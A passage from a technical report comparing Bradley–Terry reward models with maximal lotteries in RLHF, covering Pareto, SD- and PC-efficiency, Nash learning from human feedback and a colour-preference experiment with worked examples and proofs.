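# Pareto efficiency in maximal lotteries and in Bradley–Terry reward models

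## Preferences, lotteries and three meanings of Pareto efficiency

Pareto efficiency, named after Vilfredo Pareto, is a minimal standard for collective decisions. A decision is Pareto efficient if no other available option would be better for at least one person and worse for nobody. Economists use this standard to judge allocations of goods. Social choice theorists, who study mathematically how groups combine conflicting preferences, use it to test voting rules. Since about 2023, a small number of papers have applied it to the training of language models. In this setting, the voters are annotators, who compare a model's responses and say which they prefer, and the outcome of the vote is what the model then writes.

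This report compares two ways of combining annotators' judgements. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response a score, while maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Fishburn developed in the 1980s, give each response a probability. No other distribution over responses is better for every annotator than a maximal lottery, but a fitted reward model can give the higher score to a response that every annotator likes less. The comparison is imperfect because the theorem about maximal lotteries assumes a fixed list of responses and full knowledge of annotators' preferences. The best-known Bradley–Terry failures arise in a harder setting, where comparisons are sparse or one function must also score responses that nobody has compared.

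### From comparisons to a training objective

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human comparisons of its responses, then train the language model to write responses that score well. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, the classic example, the second step used about 33,000 prompts and the third 31,000. Laboratories now combine RLHF with many other training stages, including reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and tact.

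Fix one prompt, and let x and y be two responses to it. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each response has a reward r and that an annotator prefers x to y with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}} = \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. Adding ten points to every response's reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

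To find the rewards, one minimises the logistic loss over the recorded comparisons, where x is the response the annotator chose and y the one rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=\sum_{(x,y)} \log\!\left(1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}\right).$$

A comparison adds 0.05 to the sum if the reward model scores the chosen response three points above the other, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 3.05 if it scores the chosen response three points below. Minimising this sum means choosing the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, which is called maximum likelihood estimation. Some early projects let annotators express degrees of preference on an eight-point scale, but trained the reward model only on the binary choice.

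Much depends on which functions are allowed for r. With *free scores*, an idealisation, each response's score can be set independently. In practice, engineers take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. If φ(x) is the list of features that the network computes from a response x (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), the reward is ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩, a weighted sum with the same weights θ for all responses. This is a *restricted reward class*, because raising one response's score moves others. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give an example with three responses and a single feature that takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank the responses in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, but it cannot produce the other four of the six possible orders.

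The last step trains the language model itself. Call the distribution from which it draws its responses its policy, π, and the distribution it had before this step the reference, π_ref. The objective at one prompt is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)},$$

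and training averages it over many prompts. The first term is the expected reward. The second, the KL penalty, grows as the new policy moves away from the reference, and the positive number τ sets its weight. Without it the model tends to drift into odd responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. If training could reach the exact optimum, the result would be

$$\pi^{*}(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\tau}.$$

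So a small τ magnifies small differences in reward. At τ = 0.1, a half-point advantage multiplies the odds of one response against another by about 150.

### Why fitting a reward is also a vote

One dataset of comparisons contains a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator preferred the second answer. Choosing the first would have been a mistake, and with enough annotators such mistakes average out. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the assumption behind maximum likelihood, which treats people's choices as noisy reports of a common truth that the statistician recovers.

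Suppose a user writes in a panic about tomorrow's presentation, and annotators compare a brisk response with a warm one. They may disagree without any of them making a mistake. If two thirds prefer the warm response, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to that pair alone scores it log 2 ≈ 0.69 points higher. The fit is the same whether every annotator chooses the warm response with probability two thirds, or two thirds of annotators always choose it and the rest never do. More data would give a more precise estimate of the share but would not resolve the disagreement. A reward model must still give each response a single score, and any method of turning the shares into scores is in effect a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the language of estimation hides this choice among competing values.

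The estimate may still be good. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it succeeds on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

The annotators can also be written principles, such as "choose the more helpful response" and "choose the less toxic one". Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat such principles as voters in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, with methods like Constitutional AI in mind, Anthropic's procedure for judging responses against a list of principles. Unanimity is rare among hundreds of raters but could easily occur with three principles.

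### Three annotators who agree on one thing

Consider four responses, a, b, c and d, and three annotators with these rankings, best first:

- annotator 1: a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d
- annotator 2: d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c
- annotator 3: c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b

A *profile* is a list of everyone's rankings, and this report uses this one throughout. The *majority margin* of x over y is the share of annotators who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. Each entry below is the margin of the row over the column.

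| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| **b** | −1 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| **c** | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **d** | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

All three annotators prefer a to b, while majorities prefer b to c, c to d, and d to a. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator's own preferences are consistent. A procedure that repeatedly replaces the current response with one that beats it by majority vote can therefore end at a response that every annotator likes less than the first. Starting from a, it can move to d, then to c, and then to b.

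No set of rewards reproduces these preferences. By majorities of two to one, a beats c, c beats d and d beats a. To match them, Bradley–Terry would need the reward to fall by 0.69 at each step from a to c, c to d and d back to a. The total fall would be 2.08, but the changes in reward around a cycle must sum to zero. A probability distribution avoids this problem because it does not have to rank the responses, and the maximal lottery here gives a, c and d a probability of one third each.

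### Efficiency of a ranking and of a lottery

A ranking of the responses satisfies *Pareto optimality* if it places x above y whenever every annotator prefers x to y. A reward model satisfies it if it scores x higher than y in every such case. Some authors call the same condition unanimity. In the running profile, it requires only that a rank above b, which is true of twelve of the twenty-four possible rankings. The condition is weak, and every standard voting method satisfies it in the classical setting. A failure therefore attracts attention, because the rule has overridden a unanimous preference.

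The definition needs care when annotators have not compared every pair of responses. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator ranks all the responses on the list. Hollender and Kraiczy first apply the definition only to pairs on which every annotator's recorded comparison agrees, then extend it to pairs absent from the data.

Two efficiency conditions apply to lotteries, which are probability distributions over responses. The weaker is *ex post efficiency*, which requires a lottery to give zero probability to any response if there is another response that every annotator prefers to it. If annotators can be indifferent, the other response need only be preferred by at least one annotator and considered worse by none. In the running profile, a lottery is ex post efficient exactly when it gives b zero probability.

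The stronger condition compares whole lotteries, so one must first say when a person prefers one lottery to another, knowing nothing but the person's ranking. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, use *stochastic dominance*. Lottery q dominates p for annotator i if, for every response x,

$$\sum_{y\,\succeq_i\,x} q(y)\;\ge\;\sum_{y\,\succeq_i\,x} p(y),$$

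that is, if q is at least as likely as p to give something at least as good as x, wherever in the ranking x stands. Take someone who ranks a ≻ b ≻ c. A lottery with two thirds on a and one third on c dominates the uniform lottery over all three. It neither dominates nor is worse than getting b for certain, since that depends on how much the person minds c. Stochastic dominance leaves such cases open. It holds exactly when q has at least as high an expected utility as p under every utility function that fits the ranking.

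A lottery is then *SD-efficient* if no other lottery dominates it for all annotators, strictly for at least one. SD-efficiency implies ex post efficiency (Aziz 2016, *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*). In the running profile, for example, a lottery that gives b some probability is not SD-efficient, because moving that probability to a makes all three annotators better off.

The converse does not hold. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four people and four options, here labelled w, x, y and z. The first person likes w and y equally, then x, then z. The second likes x and z equally, then w, then y. The third ranks w ≻ z ≻ x ≻ y and the fourth x ≻ y ≻ w ≻ z. No option is better than another for everyone, so the uniform lottery is ex post efficient. But all four people would be better off with a coin toss between w and x. The third person, for instance, would get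 their favourite option half the time instead of a quarter of the time, and would never get their least favourite. The example also works without ties, if the first person ranks w above y and the second ranks x above z.

Aziz lists random serial dictatorship as ex post efficient but not SD-efficient. This rule draws the people in random order and lets each narrow the options to their favourites among those left. In the original example, it gives w and x probability 5/12 each and y and z 1/12 each, and the coin toss dominates this lottery too. Aziz lists strict maximal lotteries, one way of choosing a maximal lottery when there are several, as both ex post efficient and SD-efficient.

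### What majorities may demand

A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other response by majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red ≻ green ≻ blue and three rank blue ≻ red ≻ green. Blue beats both rivals by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. If the rule returns a lottery, it must give the Condorcet winner probability one.

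*Pairwise majority consistency* extends this from the winner to the whole order. If the majority preferences form a ranking, the rule must return it. Most of the five people prefer blue to red, most prefer blue to green, and all prefer red to green, so the rule must return blue ≻ red ≻ green. For restricted reward classes, Ge and colleagues apply this requirement only if some reward in the class can produce the ranking.

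In the running profile, the majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner and no majority ranking for the rule to return. Pairwise majority consistency therefore requires nothing here, but Pareto optimality still requires that a come before b. If a fifth response is added at the top of all three rankings, it becomes a Condorcet winner, though the cycle below it still prevents a majority ranking. So Condorcet consistency can apply where pairwise majority consistency does not. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a procedure that discards every majority preference whenever there is a cycle can fail to rank the Condorcet winner first. A procedure that discards only the preferences needed to break the cycle still ranks it first.

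### A ranking is not yet a policy

A reward model ranks responses, while a maximal lottery sets the probability of giving each one. We can compare their efficiency only after specifying the policy that the reward leads to.

The simplest answer is to let the KL penalty shrink to zero, so that the language model always gives its top-scoring response. If the reward's ranking is Pareto optimal, no response beats the top one for everybody, and always giving it is also SD-efficient. But the policy can be efficient even when the ranking is not. Suppose a reward model ranks c ≻ d ≻ b ≻ a in the running profile. This reverses the one pair on which everyone agrees, but the error harms nobody if the language model always answers c, because it never gives either response in that pair.

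With the penalty in place, the opposite failure is possible, where the reward ranks a pair correctly but the policy is not ex post efficient. Suppose the reward ranks a one point above b, τ = 1, and the reference model writes b ten times as often as a. After training, the model still writes b 3.7 times as often as a. No positive τ makes the policy ex post efficient while the reference gives b any probability. Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume a negligible penalty when they compare RLHF with maximal lotteries, and acknowledge that a realistic model ends up somewhere between the pretrained model and one that always gives the top-scoring response. Halpern and colleagues also warn that good properties of a reward need not carry over to the policy.

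### Who defends what

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the standard objective with maximal lotteries, which they would approximate with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards the equilibrium of a game between two models. Ge and colleagues criticise Bradley–Terry fitting because, with linear rewards, it fails Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. They propose a different rule that still returns a linear reward. The defence of Bradley–Terry assumes that each response's score can be set freely. Under that assumption, Noothigattu and colleagues showed that it is Pareto optimal, and Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that it ranks responses by their Borda scores, the average probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and try to fix the problem through the choice of comparison data,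 while Nasipuri and colleagues count the violations and try to reduce them. The survey by Halpern and colleagues adds another criterion, the average utility that a rule may lose because comparisons do not reveal how strongly people feel.

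## The case for maximal lotteries: no other lottery is better for everyone

The running profile has a cycle, so every response loses to some other response by majority. A maximal lottery is instead a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average.

### A game played with the margin table

Suppose two players each pick a response in secret. The first then receives the majority margin of their pick over the other player's, and the second pays it. With the margins of the running profile, picking a against b earns 1, while picking a against d costs 1/3. Players may also randomise. If the first draws from lottery p and the second from lottery q, the first player earns on average

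$$p^{\top}Mq=\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,M(x,y)\,q(y),$$

where M(x, y) is the margin of x over y. Lottery p is maximal if this number is zero or more for every q. A player who uses a maximal lottery never loses on average, even if the opponent knows the lottery in advance.

It isn't obvious that such a lottery exists, since in the running profile no single response has this property. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 settles the matter. In any finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, there is a value v such that the first player has a lottery that guarantees an average of at least v, and the second has one that concedes at most v. Here the players are interchangeable, because M(x, y) = −M(y, x), so v must be zero. As Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, point out, a linear program computes the lottery efficiently. One only has to test p against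 each single response, since its result against any q is an average of those results:

$$\sum_{x}p(x)\,M(x,y)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every response } y.$$

In the running profile, if a lottery gives b probability 0, the inequality for y = a reduces to p(d) ≥ p(c), the one for c to p(a) ≥ p(d), and the one for d to p(c) ≥ p(a). All three hold only if the probabilities are equal, so a, c and d get 1/3 each. Against b, this lottery wins by (1 − 1/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/3 on average, so the inequality for b holds as well. It is the only maximal lottery, because a lottery that gave b probability β > 0 would lose to it by β/3 on average, and a maximal lottery never loses on average.

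When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery that always picks it beats every other lottery, so it is the only maximal one. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig note that the rule randomises only when no such winner exists. They also report that the maximal lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks two alternatives equally. With an even number of voters, there can be many maximal lotteries. For example, if half the voters prefer x and half prefer y, every mixture of the two is maximal.

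A maximal lottery is more likely to involve randomness when there are more alternatives. Cyclical majorities seem to be uncommon in elections. In simulations with 15 voters that Brandl, Brandt and Seedig cite, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives but only 59% with fifty. With up to thirty alternatives, the maximal lottery still gave positive probability to fewer than four of them on average. A language model has far more possible responses than any ballot has candidates, so cycles are probably more common there.

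### Why no lottery is better for everyone

The proof first turns stochastic dominance into a statement about who wins when one draws from both lotteries, then adds up over annotators.

For an annotator i, let m_i(q, p) be the probability that i prefers a draw from q to an independent draw from p, minus the probability that i prefers the draw from p. In the earlier example of someone who ranks a ≻ b ≻ c, a draw from the dominating lottery (2/3 on a, 1/3 on c) is better than a draw from the uniform one 4/9 of the time and worse 2/9 of the time, so m_i(q, p) = 2/9. The claim is that if q dominates p for i, then m_i(q, p) ≥ 0, and the inequality is strict if the dominance is strict.

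To see why, number the levels of i's ranking from 1 (best) to L (worst), with tied responses on the same level. Let r be the lottery that tosses a fair coin and draws from p or from q accordingly. Give level k the score

$$s_k=\Pr(\text{a draw from } r \text{ is worse than level } k)-\Pr(\text{a draw from } r \text{ is better than level } k).$$

Going up from level k+1 to level k raises the score by r_k + r_{k+1}, the probability that r gives to those two levels. Let P_k and Q_k be the probabilities that p and q give to the top k levels together. Dominance means that Q_k ≥ P_k for every k, so q has at least as high an average score as p:

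$$\mathbb{E}_q[s]-\mathbb{E}_p[s]=\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}(Q_k-P_k)(r_k+r_{k+1})\;\ge\;0.$$

The left-hand side simplifies to m_i(q, p). Half the time r is another draw from q, and two independent draws from q have equal chances of being the better one. The other half of the time r is a draw from p. So the average score of q is ½ m_i(q, p) and that of p is −½ m_i(q, p), which gives a difference of m_i(q, p). If the dominance is strict, q gives more probability than p to the highest level where the two lotteries differ. Both factors in the sum are then positive at that level, so m_i(q, p) > 0.

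Now average over the n annotators. The majority margin is the average of their individual preferences, so

$$q^{\top}Mp=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}m_i(q,p).$$

Suppose q dominated a maximal lottery p for every annotator, and strictly for at least one. Then every term on the right would be zero or more and at least one would be positive, so q would beat p on average. But a maximal lottery never loses on average, so no such q exists and p is SD-efficient. If there are several maximal lotteries, the argument applies to each.

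The averaging step requires the size of the margins. Kreweras's original version kept only their signs, so a majority of 51% counted as much as unanimity. A table of signs is not a sum over annotators, so a change that helps every annotator may not show up in it. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018), in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, proved that among the variants of the rule, only those that use weighted majorities are Pareto efficient.

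### The stronger property

The averaging step requires only that m_i(q, p) is non-negative for every annotator and positive for at least one, so the argument proves more than SD-efficiency. In *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) study people who compare lotteries in this way, preferring q to p if, with one draw from each, the draw from q is more likely to be the better one. They call this pairwise comparison (PC). A lottery is PC-efficient if no other lottery is at least as good for everyone by PC and better for someone. PC-efficiency implies SD-efficiency, because anyone who prefers q by stochastic dominance also prefers it by pairwise comparison.

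One can read the standard as a wish to avoid regret by choosing the lottery that is less likely to leave you wishing you had drawn from the other. Unlike stochastic dominance, it can be used to compare any two lotteries, but the resulting preferences aren't always transitive. Someone who ranks a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d is indifferent between a coin toss over a and d and getting b for certain, and also between that toss and one over b and c. Yet they strictly prefer b for certain to the toss over b and c. Partly for this reason, repeated improvements don't always lead to a PC-efficient lottery. Brandt and colleagues construct a profile with five alternatives and eight voters in which, from a certain inefficient lottery, every sequence of improvements leads back to the start. Solving the margin game avoids this problem because it yields an efficient lottery directly.

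Fishburn showed in 1984 that maximal lotteries are ex post efficient. *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) strengthened this to efficiency under stochastic dominance (SD-efficiency). A later journal article, *On the tradeoff between efficiency and strategyproofness* (Aziz, Brandl and colleagues, 2018), considers four ways of extending rankings to lotteries, including stochastic dominance and pairwise comparison (PC). Brandl, Brandt and Seedig list both SD-efficiency and PC-efficiency as properties of maximal lotteries, citing Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015) for the latter.

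The last and most ambitious result starts from efficiency and derives maximal lotteries. Arrow's theorem of 1950 concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two alternatives using only people's preferences between those two, then it follows one person. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), Brandl and Brandt apply the same conditions to preferences over lotteries and also require that everyone counts equally. Only one rule meets these requirements, and the lotteries it ranks highest are the maximal ones. The result depends on people comparing lotteries by pairwise comparison, which Brandt and colleagues describe as the only possibility within a broad class that includes every expected-utility preference. The theorem therefore doesn't cover anyone who would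 accept a likely small loss for an unlikely large gain. SD-efficiency is a weaker property, but it is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Four annotators who could all do better

A second profile shows how the margin game finds an improvement that ex post efficiency misses:

- annotator 1: e ≻ g ≻ f ≻ h
- annotator 2: e ≻ h ≻ f ≻ g
- annotator 3: f ≻ g ≻ e ≻ h
- annotator 4: f ≻ h ≻ e ≻ g

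Three of the four annotators prefer e to g, but annotator 3 does not. Each of the rankings e above h, f above g and f above h also has exactly one annotator who disagrees with it. So no response is worse than another for everybody, and every lottery over the four responses is ex post efficient.

Suppose the model answers g half the time and h half the time. Annotator 1 gets their second choice or their last. If the model instead answered e half the time and f half the time, annotator 1 would get their first choice or their third, which is one step better in each case. The same is true of the other three annotators. All four would gain, whatever their utilities, even though there is no single response that they all prefer to g or to h. A filter that removes only unanimously beaten responses would remove nothing here and miss the improvement.

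The margin table shows this. The margins between e and f and between g and h are zero, while e and f each beat both g and h by three to one, a margin of 1/2. Any mixture of e and f therefore breaks even against e and f and wins against the rest, so it is maximal. A lottery that gives g and h a combined probability β > 0 is not maximal, because it loses to e by β/2 on average. The maximal lotteries are therefore exactly the mixtures of e and f, including e alone and f alone. The rule does not choose among them, though the choice matters a good deal to the annotators, since two of them like e best and the other two like f best.

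### SD-efficiency in terms of utilities

Equivalently, a lottery is SD-efficient exactly when it maximises total expected utility for some choice of utilities consistent with everyone's ranking.

*Characterizing SW-Efficiency in the Social Choice Domain* (Aziz, 2015) gives a short proof of one direction. If q dominates p, then q has a higher total than p under every set of utilities that fits the rankings, so p never has the highest total. McLennan proved the converse in 2002 for problems where people share out objects, and Carroll generalised it in 2010.

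The converse follows from the duality theory of linear programming. Start from an SD-efficient lottery p. Write P_{ik} and Q_{ik} for the probabilities that p and q give to the top k levels of annotator i's ranking. Look for the q that raises these probabilities as much as possible in total without lowering any of them. Since p is efficient, the largest possible gain is zero. Duality then supplies a weight λ_{ik} ≥ 0 for each constraint, such that

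$$\sum_{i}\sum_{k}(1+\lambda_{ik})(Q_{ik}-P_{ik})\;\le\;0\quad\text{for every lottery } q,$$

including lotteries that do lower some of the probabilities. Now let 1 + λ_{ik} be the difference in annotator i's utility between level k and level k+1. These differences are all positive, so the utilities fit the ranking, and the double sum is the total expected utility of q minus that of p. Lottery p therefore has the highest total.

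In the running profile, the following utilities do the job for the maximal lottery:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **annotator 1** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **annotator 2** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **annotator 3** | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **total** | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

The utilities in each row match that annotator's ranking. Responses a, c and d all total 9, so the maximal lottery reaches the highest possible total. So does every other lottery that gives b zero probability, including the one that always selects c, and all of these lotteries are therefore SD-efficient. The characterisation guarantees only that some suitable utilities exist. The annotators' real utilities may be very different, and under those everybody might prefer a different lottery.

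### Random dictatorship is efficient too

One objection is that the theorem is a weak reason to choose maximal lotteries, since so many other lotteries are also SD-efficient. For example, random dictatorship draws one annotator at random and returns that person's favourite response. It ignores everything below first place, yet Brandl and colleagues note that it is SD-efficient whenever nobody has ties. More generally, any lottery over responses that are each somebody's sole favourite is SD-efficient. Suppose q dominated such a lottery p. For each response x that p can return, the annotator who ranks x first would need q to give x at least as much probability as p does. Since both sets of probabilities sum to one, q would have to equal p.

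In the running profile the two rules even agree, because a, d and c are the three favourites. They come apart when annotators share a compromise. Say a user asks for comments on a poem, and the candidates are a blunt critique x, warm praise y, a set of line edits z, and a response w that does a little of each. The annotators rank them as follows:

- annotator 1: x ≻ w ≻ y ≻ z
- annotator 2: y ≻ w ≻ z ≻ x
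- annotator 3: z ≻ w ≻ x ≻ y

Random dictatorship never returns w. But w beats each of the other responses by two to one, so it is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery always returns it. Each annotator prefers w to random dictatorship's draw with probability 2/3. Random dictatorship therefore fails PC-efficiency, even in the mild version where one of the two lotteries always returns the same response.

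Maximal lotteries satisfy the stronger property and random dictatorship doesn't, which answers the objection. I think this answer is fair only if you accept pairwise comparison as the right way to compare lotteries, since annotators who care mainly about their favourite might all prefer the gamble to w.

Maximal lotteries have the stronger property, but they can reward lying. Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorship is the only rule that treats everyone equally, is ex post efficient and never rewards lying, meaning that no false ranking can raise a voter's expected utility. To some extent the problem is unavoidable. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) shows by computer that with at least four people and four alternatives, and with ties allowed, no rule that treats people and alternatives equally is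 both SD-efficient and safe from lies that help the liar under every utility function. Brandt and colleagues proved a similar impossibility for PC-efficiency without ties. It is unclear how much this matters for annotation. An annotator would need to know roughly what the others think, and Brandl, Brandt and Seedig report that nobody can manipulate maximal lotteries in a profile with a Condorcet winner.

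A pretrained language model imitates the text it learned from. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare this to drawing one of the writers at random, as in random dictatorship, with prolific writers more likely to be drawn. On this view, the model already aggregates preferences before any annotator sees its output, using a rule that nobody chose for its fairness.

### The same game between two language models

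A table of margins can't be built for a real model, because a prompt has far too many possible responses to compare them all. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore turn to Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), and prove that its target is already the maximal lottery.

In NLHF, two policies each write a response to the same prompt, and the policy whose response people prefer wins. Training looks for a policy π with the best possible chance of winning against its worst opponent π′:

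$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\sum_{x,y}\pi(x)\,\tilde P(x,y)\,\pi'(y).$$

Here P̃(x, y) is the share of people who prefer x to y, plus half the share who are indifferent. Since the shares for x and for y then sum to one, P̃(x, y) = ½ + ½M(x, y), and the chance that π wins is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\pi^{\top}M\pi'.$$

Halving the payoffs and adding a half doesn't change which policies are best, so the two games have the same solutions. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any opponent.

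The original version of NLHF counted only strict preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add the term for indifference and show that it makes no difference if indifferent annotators pick at random. Annotators usually have to pick one of two responses, so half of the indifferent ones would choose x, and the recorded share for x would already be P̃(x, y). Annotators who tend to pick whichever response comes first would violate this assumption, so the order of the responses should be randomized.

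Halpern and colleagues state that the NLHF policy and the maximal lottery coincide when there is one fixed prompt, a finite list of responses and no regularisation. Under these conditions, everything proved above also applies to the NLHF policy, so it is PC-efficient. With a KL penalty, the policy is instead the equilibrium of a modified game.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which needs no opponent model or fixed reward. At each step, SPO draws several responses from the current policy and rewards each one with its average win rate against the others. An ordinary reinforcement learning step then makes responses with higher win rates more likely. SPO finally returns an even mixture of the policies from all steps.

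The running profile shows how this differs from a reward model. Suppose the policy writes a 80% of the time, and c and d 10% each. Against that policy, d wins 62% of the time, a wins 50%, c wins 38% and b wins 10%, so training will shift probability from a to d. Once d is common, c has the highest win rate, and once c is common, a does. Against the maximal lottery, a, c and d each win half the time and b wins a third, so no shift in probability would raise the win rate. A reward model's scores don't change as the policy changes, so further training keeps shifting probability to whichever response has the highest score.

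### What else the advocates claim

Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite efficiency in their case for maximal lotteries, but they don't stress it most. They start from majority rule and argue that if most people prefer one response to every other, the model should give that response, which maximal lotteries guarantee.

Among all possible texts, there may be no single response that beats every other by majority. But there is always a Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat everything outside the group. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, it might contain many good summaries that people rank in different orders. A maximal lottery picks only from this set. Solving the margin game for the set alone gives a lottery that at least breaks even against everything inside the set and wins against everything outside. Any lottery that could pick a response from outside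 the set would lose to this one, and so could not be maximal.

*Jackpot!* also claims that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, citing Brandl and Brandt, but the phrase has several meanings. Without d in the running profile, response a beats b unanimously and c by two to one, so the maximal lottery always returns a. When d is added back, a's probability falls to 1/3 and c's rises from 0 to 1/3, although nobody has changed their mind about a and c. So the choice between a and c depends on d. Brandl and Brandt's theorem holds in the sense that the collective preference between a and c stays the same, since the majority prefers a to c with or without d. This is weaker than the definition in the main text of *Jackpot!*, which concerns which alternative the rule selects.

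The claim about duplicates is more secure and probably matters more in practice, because a language model can produce the same answer in a hundred wordings. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of c to the running profile, and every annotator ranks it right next to c. Then a and d keep their thirds, and c and its paraphrase share the remaining third. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove that, among rules meeting some basic regularity conditions, only maximal lotteries satisfy both a strong form of this property and the requirement that if two separate groups of voters would both accept a lottery, the combined group accepts it too. The guarantee covers only exact duplicates, and Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can still change the lottery, however similar they are.

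The randomness of maximal lotteries would be hard to defend in a presidential election. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig suggest that lotteries are easier to accept when a group decides often, as when an internet radio station picks the next song, because luck evens out over many decisions. A language model answers similar prompts many times a day, so it seems closer to the radio station, at least where no single answer carries high stakes.

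### Red, blue and green

To test their argument, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to name a favourite colour. They invented populations with known preferences over red, blue and green. For each population they generated 2,048 comparisons, nearly 700 for each pair of colours, by drawing two colours and one person at random and recording that person's choice. They trained one copy of the model as a reward model on these comparisons, then trained a second copy against that reward with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They trained a third copy with SPO. They did not use a KL penalty for the second or third copy.

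The first population had the preferences of the five people in the earlier colour example, where blue is the Condorcet winner. RLHF ended up answering red almost every time, and SPO blue. With green removed from the options, RLHF switched to blue and SPO stayed with blue. So adding green, which nobody ranks first, was enough to change RLHF's answer. In a third population, with cyclical majorities, SPO gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on always answering one colour (green in the reported run).

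SPO used the exact win rates from the dataset, whereas PPO relied on a reward model that had to learn them. SPO also trained for 30 epochs against PPO's 4, and 10% of the colours in its batches were drawn uniformly, which kept any colour from disappearing. I doubt that these differences explain the first result. Red wins more of its comparisons overall than blue does, so a well-fitted reward model should rank red first, and more training would only have reinforced that ranking. The third result is more sensitive to the set-up, because the three colours should get equal rewards there and which one comes out slightly ahead is a matter of chance.

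The experiments support the claims about majorities and cycles, but they provide no evidence that maximal lotteries are more efficient. In each population, every colour that RLHF settled on was somebody's favourite. Always giving that colour is PC-efficient, and therefore also SD-efficient, because any change would be worse for that person. RLHF overruled a majority in the first population and broke a tie arbitrarily in the third, but in neither case could another lottery have made everyone better off. Three one-word answers are also an easy case for a reward model, which can in effect set each answer's score independently.

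## The case against Bradley–Terry: a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

A reward model for a chatbot's responses can't set each score independently, because all the scores come from the same weights. Ge and colleagues proved that this constraint alone can make a Bradley–Terry model violate Pareto optimality. The model can give a higher score to the response that every annotator ranks lower, even if its training data include every annotator's complete ranking.

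### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues call their setting linear social choice. The reward is again a weighted sum of known features, ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩. Each annotator i now also ranks the responses by a sum of this form, ⟨θ_i, φ(x)⟩, with their own weights θ_i. The learner receives the rankings but not the annotators' weights.

A linear reward with two features can produce at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings of four responses. If the number of features stays fixed, this fraction shrinks quickly as the number of responses grows.

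Halpern and colleagues explain that the linear setting corresponds to training only the reward model's new output layer and freezing the rest of the network. Engineers often train the rest too, which changes the features. The linear model is a simplified special case that researchers chose because they can analyse it.

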